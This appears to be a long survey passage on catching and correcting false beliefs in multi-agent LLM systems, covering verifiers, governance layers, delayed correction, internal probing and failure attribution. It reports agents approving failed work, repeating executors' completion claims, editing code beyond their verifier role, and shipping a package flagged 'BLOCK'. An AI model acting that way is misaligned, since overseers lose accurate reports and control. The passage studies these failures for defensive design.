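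Expiry dates make agents check old claims again. In *Caching for the Future*, Bhandari, Wadhwani and colleagues (2026) gave each memory a lifespan based on its type of information, which improved results on tests with changing facts. Those facts had gone out of date rather than being false from the start, so there is less evidence that expiry protects against errors like the 12%.

The choice of clock matters too. *Governing Evolving Memory in LLM Agents* (2026) proposes removing or archiving a memory when its weight falls below a threshold, with the weight following a Weibull curve:

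w = exp(−(t/η)^κ)

η sets how quickly the weight falls, κ sets the shape of the curve, and *t* is the time since an agent last retrieved the memory. With η at 30 days, κ at 1 and a threshold of one half, an unused entry expires after about 21 days. But if some agent retrieves the entry every week, its weight never falls below 0.79. A false claim that agents retrieve often would therefore stay in memory indefinitely, while a true fact that no agent needed would disappear. To catch errors, *t* should be measured from when someone last checked the claim against its source.

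Expiry and removal can both delete true claims. *When Should LLM Agents Forget?* (2026) recommends that developers ensure decisions to keep or delete memories are auditable and, where possible, reversible. If an agent wrongly withdraws the 21% figure, another agent can then restore it without inspecting the parts again.

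## Checking claims and undoing false ones

Correcting a false claim after it has spread requires fixing every copy of it and all the work that depends on it. Stopping the claim at the first handoff takes less work, and developers usually try to do this with a verifier, an agent or tool that checks claims before others rely on them. How much a verifier helps depends on how many false claims it catches, how many true ones it rejects, and whether it makes the same mistakes as the agents it checks.

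### One check or two

Suppose a group produces 1,000 claims, of which 100 are false. A verifier catches 80% of the false claims and wrongly rejects 5% of the true ones. It lets through 20 false claims and 855 true ones, so the share of accepted claims that are false is

20 / (20 + 855) ≈ 2.3%

A developer could add a second verifier with the same error rates and accept only the claims that pass both:

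| Checks | False claims left | True claims left | Share of accepted claims that are false |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 900 | 10% |
| One | 20 | 855 | 2.3% |
| Two, with independent errors | 4 | 812 | 0.5% |
| Two, with an error correlation of 0.5 | 12 | 834 | 1.4% |
| Two, with the same blind spots | 20 | 855 | 2.3% |

The row with a correlation of 0.5 uses the formula for joint errors from Gorbett and colleagues, who also give limits that hold for any pair of verifiers. A pair never accepts more false claims than its better verifier accepts alone. It accepts at least as many as two independent verifiers would, unless the two tend to err on different claims.

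The result also depends on how many claims were false to begin with. If 400 of the 1,000 were false, 12% of the claims accepted after a single check would be false.

Adding more checks of the same kind eventually stops helping. *Partially Correlated Verifier Cascades in LLM Harnesses* (2026) models a series of checks in which each false claim has its own chance of passing. Suppose 10 of 100 false claims pass every check, and the other 90 pass each check one time in nine. The first check catches 80% of the false claims. The second leaves about 11 and the third about 10, and no further check can remove those 10. The share of accepted claims that are false falls to 1.29% after three checks, then rises to 1.35% after four because each check also rejects 5% of the remaining true claims.

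The same paper argues that developers should measure a verifier on mistakes made by the model it will check, because a verifier that is excellent at catching random errors may still be poor at catching that model's mistakes. *Variation in Verification* (2025) paired 15 models as authors with 15 as verifiers and found that verifiers had more trouble catching the errors of stronger authors. Weak authors more often contradicted themselves, which made their errors easy to spot. A verifier could accept a wrong answer because it tends to make the same mistake or because it is too lenient with every model. To tell these apart, *Verification Mirage* (2026) compares how often a model accepts its own wrong answers with how often it accepts other models' wrong answers, without telling it who wrote them.

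Real verifiers are often worse than the one in the example. According to the review *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a language model checking answers to mathematics problems accepted 33.6% of the wrong ones and rejected 16.2% of the right ones. At those rates, if 10% of claims were false before checking, 4.3% of the accepted claims would be false. AceMath-7B-RM, a specialized model, was stricter. It accepted only 2.0% of artificially corrupted answers, but it rejected 39.2% of correct ones.

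### Evidence from outside the model

When a second copy of a model reviews a draft, it tends to miss the same errors as the author because it has the same training and often reads the same text. Tests, database queries and original documents can also be wrong, but for different reasons, such as a missing test case or an outdated record. These outside checks cover only what they were designed to cover. For example, recalculating the supplier's defect rate from the inspection log would expose the wrong figure, but not whether the 400 parts were a fair sample.

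Agents rarely seek out such evidence unless the system makes them. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (Shekkizhar, Jwalapuram and colleagues, 2026) studied more than 2,500 runs in which agents working for different people or organizations had to cooperate, negotiate or trade. The agents ran on recent models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6. The study found no case of an agent going back to a source to check another agent's factual claim. One lead agent accepted text that a colleague had quoted from websites and reported "Four distinct outlets, zero contradictions" without opening any of the sites. Agents sometimes repeated a calculation, but they checked facts only where the system required it, for example by automatically failing a round if two results differed too much.

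Agents sometimes failed to act on a problem that they or another agent had noticed. A shopping agent saw that a merchant claimed to be out of stock while a warehouse record showed available units, but it gave up on the purchase anyway. In another case, a security agent marked a malicious package "BLOCK", but the agent in charge of the software release shipped it.

Shekkizhar and colleagues labeled most of the runs automatically and may have missed some checks. They also designed the scenarios to expose failures, so the study doesn't show how common these failures are in ordinary use.

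### How verifiers fail in practice

Verification problems made up 23.5% of the failures in MAST, the list that Cemri and colleagues developed from transcripts of multi-agent systems. *Think Locally, Explain Globally* (2026) gives the breakdown:

| Failure | Share of all failures |
|---|---|
| Stopping before the task is finished | 6.2% |
| No check, or an incomplete one | 8.2% |
| A check that approves wrong output | 9.1% |

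Incorrect checks were slightly more common than missing ones, so adding a verifier to every system would not solve the problem. These shares count only failures, so they don't show how often verifiers approve the bad work they check.

In *TeamBench*, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026) measured that rate directly. They divided software and data tasks among three agents. A planner read the full requirements, an executor wrote the code from a short brief, and a verifier compared the result with the requirements and gave a verdict. Each agent ran in a separate container, so none could take over the whole job. A fixed program then graded the work, and the researchers compared each verdict with that grade.

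One experiment covered all 27 ways of assigning Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-5.4 Mini to the three roles. The verifiers approved 49.4% of the submissions that failed the grader. This rate was 36% when GPT-5.4 Mini was the verifier, 60% for Haiku and 77% for Gemini. The verifiers rejected less than 19% of the submissions that passed the grader.

Approval from such a verifier is weak evidence that work is correct when most of the work is bad. If a quarter of submissions were correct, which is roughly the pass rate of the better teams in this experiment, about 60 to 65% of the approved ones would still be wrong.

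The 49.4% figure excludes 942 cases in which the verifier never gave a verdict. Counting those as refusals to approve lowers it to 22.3%. A developer whose system ships only approved work could use the lower figure, but a verifier that often gives no answer is also a poor safeguard.

Kim and colleagues read 384 of the wrong approvals and found three patterns. Some verifiers, most often Haiku, approved the work without looking at the executor's evidence. Others, most often Gemini, repeated the executor's statement that it had finished. The rest tried to rewrite the code instead of judging it. Verifiers tried to edit the code 256 times when only their instructions defined their role and 72 times when the software enforced it. Enforcement did not significantly change how many tasks the teams completed.

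In a separate test on 155 tasks, with Gemini 3 Flash in every role, removing the verifier raised the average score by 5.5 points. Gemini was the most lenient of the three verifiers, so this result may not apply to a better one. Full teams beat a single agent by 15.7 points on average on the hardest tasks, but did worse on tasks the single agent already handled fairly well. Kim and colleagues suggest that on easier tasks, verifiers interfered with work that would have passed. All three models are small and no longer new, so current leading models may be better verifiers.

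People working with agents were also quick to approve. Sessions with one person and two agents lasted a median of three minutes, compared with 26 minutes for teams of three people, and 16 of the 17 sessions with agents ended with an approval.

### What a late correction has to undo

A verifier that finds an error late leaves more work to repair. Xie and colleagues planted a false claim in a simulated software team and corrected it at different steps. They counted "polluted rounds", a measure of how much the agents had produced from the false claim before the correction:

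| Step at which the correction arrived | Agent that received it | Polluted rounds |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | Architect | 1.0 |
| 4 | Quality engineer | 2.9 |
| 6 | Architect | 3.9 |

The researchers call this "consensus inertia" and argue that a group becomes harder to correct as its work accumulates. The table supports only part of that argument, because it shows how much there is to undo but not whether the agents accepted the correction or repaired anything. The count would rise over time even in a group that accepted every correction immediately. Johnson and Seifert found that, in people, an immediate correction worked no better than a later one.

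### When a strong correction arrives late

A late correction might even push a group past the truth. Itkin studied this possibility in a mathematical model of agents that average their beliefs while a verifier pushes them toward the correct value. The verifier needs time to look things up, so it responds to what the agents believed several rounds ago. Itkin (2026), in *Delayed Verification in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, shows that the network splits into separate patterns of error, each of which follows the equation

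e(t+1) = a × e(t) − β × e(t − δ)

Here e is the distance from the truth, δ is the delay in rounds, and β is the strength of the correction. The number a, between 0 and 1 in the main case, is the share of the error that survives a round of discussion. (If faulty agents keep pushing the group, the equation has another constant term.) Discussion removes little of the error when few agents are connected to a colleague who knows the truth. In that case a is close to 1, and the error dies out only if

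β < 2 sin(π / (4δ + 2))

The limit is 1 for a delay of one round, about 0.62 for two rounds and 0.28 for five, so a slower verifier has to make smaller corrections.

Suppose the agents in the supplier example all believe the defect rate is 12% when it is really 21%. The verifier's response lags by two rounds, and discussion does not reduce the error (a = 1).

| Round | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 6 | 8 | 10 | 12 |
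|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Estimate (%) with β = 0.3 | 12.0 | 14.7 | 17.4 | 20.1 | 22.0 | 23.3 | 22.4 | 21.1 | 20.5 |
| Estimate (%) with β = 0.8 | 12.0 | 19.2 | 26.4 | 33.6 | 35.0 | 20.6 | 1.6 | 11.2 | 42.0 |

With the weaker correction, the agents overshoot a little and then settle near 21%. With the stronger one, they have passed 21% by round 2, but the verifier is still reacting to the old figure of 12% and pushes them higher. Each swing is larger than the last. The estimate would fall below zero by round 17, so the equation can show when a group becomes unstable but not what real agents would do next.

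Agents can overshoot when a verifier tells them how far to move their estimates and the correction is delayed. If the verifier instead sends the value itself, such as "84 of 400, or 21%", each agent can compare it with its current estimate. A delay then postpones the correction but gives the agents no reason to overshoot.

The first version of the paper, *Delayed Verification Destabilizes Multi-Agent LLM Belief* (June 2026), also claimed that answers grounded in facts escape the problem because truth is an "absorbing boundary". An estimate can be too high or too low, but an answer's degree of error cannot fall below zero, so the paper argued that a group that reaches the truth would stay there. Itkin dropped this general claim in the September revision. The argument works if nothing keeps pushing agents away from the truth, but if a faulty agent keeps repeating a falsehood, the error can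 rise again. In one of Itkin's examples, the error cycles forever through 0, 0, 1, 2, 2, 1.

The experiments with language models do not settle the question. Agents running on six open models estimated numbers while a program calculated corrections from their earlier estimates. With β at 0.5, the estimates swung to both sides of the truth in 58% to 100% of runs when the corrections were five rounds old, compared with at most 4% when they were current. But the agents were told to follow the program's suggestion, so the results mostly show that they can carry out the equation.

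A more natural test used 400 factual questions. Three agents discussed each question with four others that always gave a wrong answer, while a verifier with access to evidence commented either immediately or five rounds late. The delay made no clear difference to how often the three agents were right (59.8% without the delay and 61.2% with it on one set of questions, and 78.1% and 79.1% on the other). They declined to answer so often that Itkin could not tell whether their errors fluctuated more or less with the delay.

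The model can also be used to choose where to place a limited number of correctors, which are agents that have the evidence. The procedure adds them one at a time, each time choosing the position that most reduces a measure of how far random disturbances would move the group from the truth. This achieves at least 63% of the best possible reduction. In a network of three tightly connected clusters, placing eight correctors this way lowered the measure from 9.1 to 2.3. Random placement lowered it to 2.5, and choosing the agents with the most connections lowered it only to 2.9. Extra correctors probably add little in a part of the network that already has one. Nobody has yet tested the procedure on language models.

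### Screening every message

Xie and colleagues built a "governance layer", software that sits between agents and inspects each message before anyone else receives it. It works in five steps:

1. GPT-4o mini splits the message into single claims that can each be true or false.
2. A small language model compares each claim with a record of claims that the system has already confirmed.
3. The layer sorts the claims. Green claims follow from the record, red claims contradict it, and yellow claims do neither.
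4. Depending on the setting, the layer looks up yellow claims in a knowledge base and asks GPT-4o mini to judge them. The "Speed" setting skips this step, "Balanced" does it only for agents in central positions, and "Strict" does it for every yellow claim.
5. If the message contains a red claim, the layer returns it to its author with the conflicting evidence and an instruction to rewrite it. Otherwise it sends the message on and updates the record.

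An author gets a limited number of attempts. After that, the layer removes claims that are still red and forwards unresolved yellow ones with a warning, so one dispute cannot halt the whole project.

The researchers tested the layer on three frameworks (MetaGPT, AutoGen and LangGraph) by planting false claims, some of them presented as company policy or urgent security advice. They compared the layer with asking agents to review their own messages, a guard that judges whole messages (AGrail), and a guard that controls which agent may act next.

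| Defense | Final output free of the false claim | Free of it and usable | Tokens per safe result | Seconds per safe result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-review | 32% | 32% | 12,749 | 92 |
| AGrail | 79% | 11% | 19,902 | 99 |
| Control over who acts next | 76% | 16% | 13,323 | 65 |
| Governance layer, Speed | 89% | 88% | 21,227 | 150 |
| Governance layer, Balanced | 93% | 91% | 30,844 | 180 |
| Governance layer, Strict | 94% | 93% | 57,610 | 218 |

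The two guards kept many false claims out of the final output, but mostly by stopping the agents from finishing anything usable. The governance layer removed individual claims and let the rest of the message through.

Some results were worse than its averages. In LangGraph, the Speed setting kept out only 58.3% of claims presented as company policy, and all three settings stopped 76.7% of those presented as security advice. The researchers also built the knowledge base themselves, whereas a company's knowledge base might contain nothing about a given claim.

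To find out which parts mattered, they removed them one at a time from the Strict version:

| Version | Final output free of the false claim | Tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Without splitting messages into claims | 40.0% | 11,663 |
| Without screening and verification | 14.4% | 14,708 |
| Without blocking and returning messages | 3.1% | 34,991 |
| No governance layer | 2.2% | 7,365 |

A system that detected false claims but didn't block them was hardly better than no defense, and it used almost five times as many tokens. The release agent that shipped a package marked "BLOCK" failed in the same way. A verdict has to control what happens next, for example by blocking a package's release until someone resolves the objection.

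Xie and colleagues use "rollback" to mean returning a message before other agents have read its claim. Withdrawing a claim after others have built on it is harder, and these experiments did not test it. The layer's record could help because it stores which claims support or contradict one another. The software could follow those links to find the work that needs rechecking.

### When a confirmed claim is false

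The governance layer treats its own record as correct, so one mistake there can make it block true claims. Suppose the layer wrongly confirms that the supplier's defect rate is 12%. It will then mark every repetition of the figure green. If the researcher later discovers the mistake and reports 21%, the layer will mark the correction red and return it with the 12% figure as evidence against it. When the researcher runs out of attempts, the layer will remove the true figure from the message.

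The small model that compares claims with the record can cause such mistakes by judging that an unsupported claim follows from the record. On a test of claims labeled by people, it did this with 2.3% of the claims that did not follow, compared with 20.5% for GPT-4o mini. Only 80% of the claims it marked green should have been marked green. The published percentages fit a test of about 52 claims, in which 80% would be four of the five claims marked green, so the true rate is very uncertain. A larger version of the same model made no such mistakes on this test, but the researchers used the small one because they had limited computing power.

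"Confirmed" should therefore be a status that an agent can challenge with evidence. When a new claim conflicts with a confirmed one, the software could keep both and check them against the original source, instead of assuming that the older one is right. The record would need to store where each claim came from and how it was checked. An entry confirmed against the inspection log deserves more protection than one that a language model found plausible. A challenge should have to include a source or identify a specific error, so that an agent can't reopen settled questions just by repeating itself.

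### Where to spend a limited checking budget

Checking everything is expensive, and it also rejects true claims. Take the verifier from the start of this section, which checks claims of which 10% are false. For each claim it checks, it catches a false one 8% of the time and wrongly rejects a true one 4.5% of the time. If a wrong rejection costs as much as one more check, the verifier pays for itself when an undetected false claim would do more than

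(1 + 0.045) / 0.08 ≈ 13

times as much damage as a check costs. A typing error in a note that nobody reuses won't meet that standard, but a defect rate that decides a contract easily will.

The damage a false claim does depends largely on how much later work relies on it, which is a reason to check raw facts at the first handoff. In Singh and Pawar's pipeline, errors were also easiest to find there. The Balanced setting, which verifies uncertain claims only when they come from central agents, was almost as effective as the Strict setting on average and used about half as many tokens. It saved almost no tokens in LangGraph, probably because most messages there pass through the hub.

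The Speed setting used the fewest resources and provided most of the protection. It never looked up uncertain claims, yet it kept the false claim out of 89% of final outputs, only five points fewer than Strict. It therefore makes sense to start by comparing messages with an accurate record and blocking those that contradict it. This check can't catch errors about facts missing from the record, such as a defect rate that only the researcher has seen, so outside verification should go to those facts first.

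If the supplier team could make only one check, it should have software recalculate the defect rate from the inspection log before the analyst starts work. If it could make a second, it should compare the 15% limit with the signed contract rather than review the draft again, because the recommendation depends on the limit as much as on the defect rate, and nobody has checked the limit.

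## Monitoring what the agents believe

The operator of a group of agents can read what the agents tell one another, question each agent separately, and trace the sources of its claims. If the agents run on an open model, the operator can also examine the model's internal activity as it answers. Any of these methods may expose a false belief before someone acts on it, but they can give conflicting evidence about what the same agent believes.

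### Similarity and accuracy

Psychologists usually measure shared mental models in two stages, according to *Evaluating shared mental model measures*. They find out which concepts each team member connects, then calculate how much the members' answers overlap. One method is to collect relatedness ratings, as Lim and Klein did with soldiers. Another is to have people make a concept map by arranging the team's actions in a meaningful order. DeChurch and Mesmer-Magnus note that an order reveals less about how people organize their knowledge than a network built from ratings does.

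In *Assessing the similarity of mental models of operating room team members*, people put 20 tasks in order. Two people's similarity on a task was 1 − d/19, where d is the difference between their ranks and 19 is the largest possible difference. If one person ranked a task third and another ranked it eighth, their similarity would be 1 − 5/19, or about 0.74.

The formula affects which ratings count as similar. If one person rates three pairs 1, 2 and 3 and another rates them 5, 6 and 7, their ratings correlate perfectly but are four points apart on every pair. *Adaptive Team Performance*, a study of teams whose membership changes, therefore measured both correlation and distance.

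Measuring accuracy also requires a standard to compare answers with, and experts may not fully agree on one. The three captains who set Lim and Klein's standard had an average similarity of only 0.71 for taskwork and 0.59 for teamwork. With AI agents, an operator can often use a document as the standard.

An operator could adapt this to agents by asking each one the same few questions about facts and roles. *Checklist- and algorithm-based simulation training produce comparable improvements*, a study of trauma teams, asked who was responsible for each task and who should report problems to whom. The table shows how an operator might score invented answers from the four agents in the supplier example. Similarity is the share of the six pairs of agents whose answers match, and accuracy is the share of agents that answer correctly.

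| Question | Answers | Similarity | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| What limit does the contract set? | All say 15% | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Who has the inspection log? | Three say the researcher, one says the reviewer | 0.5 | 0.75 |
| What is the defect rate? | All say 12% | 1.0 | 0 |

An operator without the inspection log could calculate similarity but not accuracy for the last question, and would see that the agents agreed perfectly.

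The operator can ask these questions in a copy of each agent's context and then delete the copy, so the questions don't affect the agent's work. But the copy includes the group's discussion, so the agent may repeat the group's answer even in private.

### Silent dissent

An agent that gives way to a majority may still have worked out the fact behind its original answer. *Silent Dissent* (Ni and Zou, 2026) looked for such facts inside four open models, using questions that take two steps to answer. When asked for the capital of the country where the Sagrada Familia is located, for example, a model has to work out that the country is Spain before it can answer "Madrid". Ni and Zou call Spain the "bridge", and nobody in the conversation mentions it.

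In Ni and Zou's experiment, the agent first answered a question alone. Three scripted peers then all gave the same wrong answer, and the agent answered again. The experiment used only questions that the model had answered correctly alone.

They then examined the model as it began its second answer. A language model processes text through a series of layers, each passing a long list of numbers to the next. A tool called the Jacobian lens translates the numbers from a middle layer into a ranking of the words the model is ready to produce. Ni and Zou counted the bridge as present if it ranked in the top 100 out of at least 128,000 word fragments. Their score is how often the bridge was present minus how often an unrelated place from another question ranked as high. A score near 0 means the bridge appeared no more often than the unrelated place.

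They also repeated the test with the agent's first answer hidden from it. The scores are for agents that gave in.

| Model | Gave in | Bridge score | Gave in, first answer hidden | Bridge score, first answer hidden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 8% | 0.85 | 89% | 0.43 |
| Gemma-4-E4B | 25% | 0.24 | 36% | 0.37 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 39% | 0.22 | 73% | 0.29 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 90% | 0.03 | 71% | 0.25 |

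In three of the models, agents that stated the majority's answer often still represented the bridge to their own answer. The highest score, 0.85, comes from only 54 agents. Few agents gave in to the majority on questions about capitals, so most of the evidence comes from questions about people's birthplaces and universities.

The results from agents whose first answer was hidden make the finding harder to interpret. Those agents could not read the bridge from their earlier answer, so they must have worked it out again from the question. A model may do that whenever it reads a question it can answer, whether or not it still favors its original answer. In three of the models, agents that gave in also represented the bridge behind the peers' answer. Ni and Zou warn that their readout detects "a represented premise, not a belief".

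A low bridge score also doesn't show that an agent sincerely changed its mind. When a coordinator told agents what to say regardless of what they believed, the score fell to 0.25 for Qwen3.5-4B and to 0.04 or less for the others, even though nobody had tried to persuade them. These agents may have had no need to work out their own answer.

Ni and Zou first tried to read the agent's own answer directly, as a multiple-choice letter. In 1,000 cases where a coordinator dictated the letter to report, their readout never ranked the agent's own letter first. Their main result depends on how many of the top-ranked words are counted. Counting only the top 10 reduces the score to 0.12 for Qwen3.5-4B and to zero for the other models.

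Another experiment tested whether the bridge could still affect the answer. In agents that had given in, strengthening the bridge brought back the original answer in 41% of attempts with Qwen3.5-4B and 19% with Qwen3.6-27B, compared with 8% and 9% for strengthening an unrelated place. Strengthening the bridge had no effect with Gemma and Llama.

Agents that conform may state answers different from the ones they represent internally. After one round of debate among three copies of a model, counting the represented answers was no more accurate than counting the stated ones. It did better only in later rounds with Qwen3.6-27B, when many agents had switched to answers that no peer had given. Reading the represented answers could help an operator choose which agents to question further, but it can't replace a vote on the stated ones.

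Hiding an agent's first answer from it made Qwen3.5-4B give in far more often and Llama somewhat less often. Private questioning may also get different answers depending on whether the agent's history is visible, so an operator should test whether a copy answers differently when it can see what the agent said earlier.

### What changes an agent's mind

An agent usually explains why it changed its answer, but it may have settled on the new answer before writing the explanation. Batra, Thukral and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Who Convinced Whom?*, using debates among three copies of a small open model. In cases where an agent had changed its answer after reading the others' messages, they reran it up to the point where it had read those messages but written nothing, and made it answer immediately. If this answer matched the one it had eventually given in the debate, they counted the change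 as already settled. For comparison, other agents reconsidered the same questions for the same number of rounds without seeing anyone else's messages.

| Model | Changes already settled, in debate | Changes already settled, alone | Extra unanimous wrong answers in debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 65.4% | 22.3% | 3.1 points |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 52.4% | 35.4% | 7.4 points |
| Gemma-4-E4B | 48.5% | 12.6% | 3.6 points |

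At least about half of the changes in debate were therefore predictable before the agent had written any reasoning. In those cases, writing the explanation didn't produce the decision, though the explanation may still describe what persuaded the agent. In the remaining cases, the reasoning may have affected the decision.

The reasoning in other agents' messages strongly influenced the agents that read them. For Qwen, a message with only the reasoning shifted the agent's preference about twice as much as one with only the answer. Another agent's message also became much more persuasive when Batra and colleagues presented the same text as the reader's own earlier opinion. All three models gave more weight to a source's stated track record than to whether the source was a professor. A record of what influenced an agent should therefore include both what each source wrote and how the system described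 the source.

Debate improved accuracy by only about one percentage point over a vote on the agents' first answers, and it made their mistakes more alike. On questions where they had initially disagreed, three agents were equivalent to 1.02 to 1.07 independent voters after twelve rounds of debate, compared with 1.70 to 2.10 after reconsidering alone.

### Finding the agent and step responsible

Sometimes an operator learns of a false belief only after the group has failed. Researchers then try to find the decisive error, which is the earliest step whose correction would have turned the failure into a success. In the supplier example, the decisive error is the researcher agent's copying mistake. The reviewer could also have saved the report by asking for the inspection log, but only at a later step.

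Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, created the first benchmark for this task, called Who&When, from the failures of 127 groups of agents. Their best method named the right agent 53.5% of the time and the right step 14.2% of the time. Two methods from October 2026 do better:

| Method | Hand-built system: agent / step | Automatically built systems: agent / step |
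|---|---|---|
| Error-propagation modeling | 74.1% / 32.8% | 66.7% / 50.0% |
| BLADE | 58.6% / 31.0% | 66.7% / 54.0% |

The first method, from *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (Liao, Zhai and colleagues, 2026), traces the information behind the final mistake backward. It also looks for loops in which agents repeat themselves without progress, and picks up to four possible causes. A language model then judges whether correcting each one would have prevented the failure.

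*BLADE* (Guo, Long and Zhang, 2026) checks how each agent used the information it received. In one case, a program correctly identified Braintree and Honolulu as the two birthplaces of US presidents that are farthest apart. The next agent misread the result as Honolulu and Quincy, and the error reached the final answer. A diagram of which agents relied on which would connect the two steps without showing which was at fault. In the paper's tests, using such dependencies alone gave mixed results, and adding checks of how agents used their sources raised step accuracy by 2.4 to 3.4 points.

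The choice of judging model matters as much as the method. The simplest method is to give a model the whole transcript and ask it to identify the faulty step. On the automatically built systems, this method scored 15.9% in Liao and colleagues' comparison but 50.0% with the model that Guo and colleagues used.

Some higher scores on newer benchmarks are misleading. Who&When Pro contains 12,326 failed runs. According to *ReCast* (2026), the benchmark's creators inserted an error into each of many successful runs and kept those that then failed. Xu and Gao (2026), in *Auditing Failure Attribution*, found that the inserted errors can be easy to recognize. In two of the benchmark's systems, a simple classifier that read each step in isolation found the error in 95% to 100% of runs. In one of those systems, the agent's written reasoning always stopped at or near the inserted error. Models trained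 on that system scored at least 99.7%, but lost 31 to 99 points when Xu and Gao added reasoning after the error.

People also disagree about which agent or step is to blame. In *Seeing the Whole Elephant* (2026), experts' independent first judgments had an agreement score of 0.72 for the agent and 0.64 for the step, where 1 is perfect agreement. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) recommends treating an attribution as a claim and including enough evidence for another reviewer to challenge it. At current accuracy, an automatic attribution is a useful suggestion about where to look first.

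### Recording each change of belief

Operators would have less to reconstruct if the system recorded agents' beliefs as they changed. In *Auditable Belief Updates as a Missing Safety Layer for LLM-Powered Multi-Agent Systems*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) propose keeping these beliefs in a structured record outside the language model. Each entry includes the belief's strength, the agent's uncertainty, the supporting evidence and the source's reliability.

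A language model proposes each change and identifies the text that supports it. Software then checks where the evidence came from and whether several messages trace back to the same source. The system accepts the change, makes it smaller, holds it for verification or rejects it, and records the decision. By contrast, the governance layer described earlier checks claims in messages but doesn't record why each agent accepted them.

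The largest change the system allows is

B = ηQ(1 − u)(1 − r)

where Q is the quality of the evidence, u is the uncertainty about the claim, r measures signs of pressure such as urgency or repetition, and η sets the scale. Suppose η is 1 and u is 0.2. With strong evidence and no pressure (Q = 0.9, r = 0), a belief could move by up to 0.72 on a scale from 0 to 1. With weak evidence and a lot of repetition (Q = 0.2, r = 0.5), it could move by only 0.08. One feature of the formula is questionable. It allows smaller changes when uncertainty is high, which is often when an agent most needs to learn from new evidence.

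In a test of the proposal, an agent running on GPT-4o mini faced 240 attempts to plant unsupported beliefs over four rounds, some of which repeated claims from a single source. The system reduced the number of successful attempts from 74 to zero and blocked none of 219 legitimate changes. When the researchers removed the checks for common sources and accumulated small changes, 74 attempts succeeded again. But the attacks targeted the weaknesses these checks address, and the researchers did not test forged provenance.

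In a separate test without a defense, 67.9% of 1,013 deceptive requests led to an unsafe response. The proposed system reduced this to 8.2% and blocked 2.5% of harmless cases. A stricter model-based check reduced it to 3.7% but blocked 25.1% of harmless cases.

The proposal's greatest weakness is that an agent's stated reason for a change may not be the real one. Batra and colleagues' results suggest that many explanations come after the decision. The record should therefore include what software can observe, especially the agent's answers before and after the change and everything it read in between. An operator can also test a stated reason by removing the cited message from a copy of the agent's context and asking again. If the copy still changes its answer, that message wasn't necessary for the change, although another message may have had the same effect.

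### An example log

Suppose a planner and an auditor join the supplier team, and the auditor reads the inspection log independently. The record below and the indicators calculated from it are illustrations. No study has tested whether these indicators predict errors.

| Entry | Agent | Answer | Stated reason | Read since its last answer | Origin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Researcher | 12% | "From the inspection log" | Inspection log | Researcher's note |
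| 2 | Analyst | 12% | "The researcher's finding" | Researcher's note | Researcher's note |
| 3 | Writer | 12% | "The analyst's figures" | Analyst's summary | Researcher's note |
| 4 | Reviewer | Unsure | "I can't check this figure" | Writer's draft | Researcher's note |
| 5 | Planner | Unsure | "There is only one source" | Researcher's note | Researcher's note |
| 6 | Auditor | 21% | "84 of 400 parts" | Inspection log | Auditor's own reading |
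| 7 | Reviewer | 12% | "The analysis supports it" | Analyst's summary | Researcher's note |
| 8 | Planner | 12% | "Several colleagues confirm it" | Writer's draft and reviewer's approval | Researcher's note |

Three indicators summarize the record:

- **Share agreeing:** five of the six agents endorse 12%, or 83%.
- **Independent origins:** all five trace the figure to the researcher's note, so it has one origin.
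- **Changes without new evidence:** two of the five agents that adopted 12%, or 40%, did so after reading only more messages based on a note whose figure they had already seen. These were the reviewer in entry 7 and the planner in entry 8.

An origin here means a separate reading of the evidence. The 12% and 21% figures both come from the same inspection log, so counting documents would give them a single shared origin. Counting readings gives each figure one origin, so the five agents have no more evidence than the auditor. The operator should open the inspection log instead of asking for another vote.

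### False alarms and costs

A warning for every widely accepted claim with one origin would produce many false alarms. For example, the 15% limit comes from a single contract, and the agents are right to agree on it. If 300 claims in a project fit this pattern and 15 are false, 95% of the warnings would be false alarms. The operator could investigate only the claims that an important decision depends on, such as whether to renew the contract.

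A monitor that warns only when an agent changes its belief without new evidence would give fewer warnings, but it would miss the original four-agent chain, where every agent accepted the 12% figure the first time it saw it. It would also flag some improvements, because agents sometimes notice their own mistakes when they reconsider.

The count of origins can be wrong too. Two copies of a model might misread the same table in the same way, and the record would show two origins. If an agent repeats a claim without naming its source, the claim might look like a new finding.

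Private questioning can require a lot of computation. Asking six agents about ten claims, one at a time, after each of eight rounds takes 480 questions. If every context contains 20,000 tokens, the model processes about 9.6 million tokens. Asking once, just before the company decides, takes 60 questions and 1.2 million tokens, but by then the agents may have built a lot of work on a false claim. Recording which messages each agent receives requires much less computation, because the software that delivers the messages already has that information.
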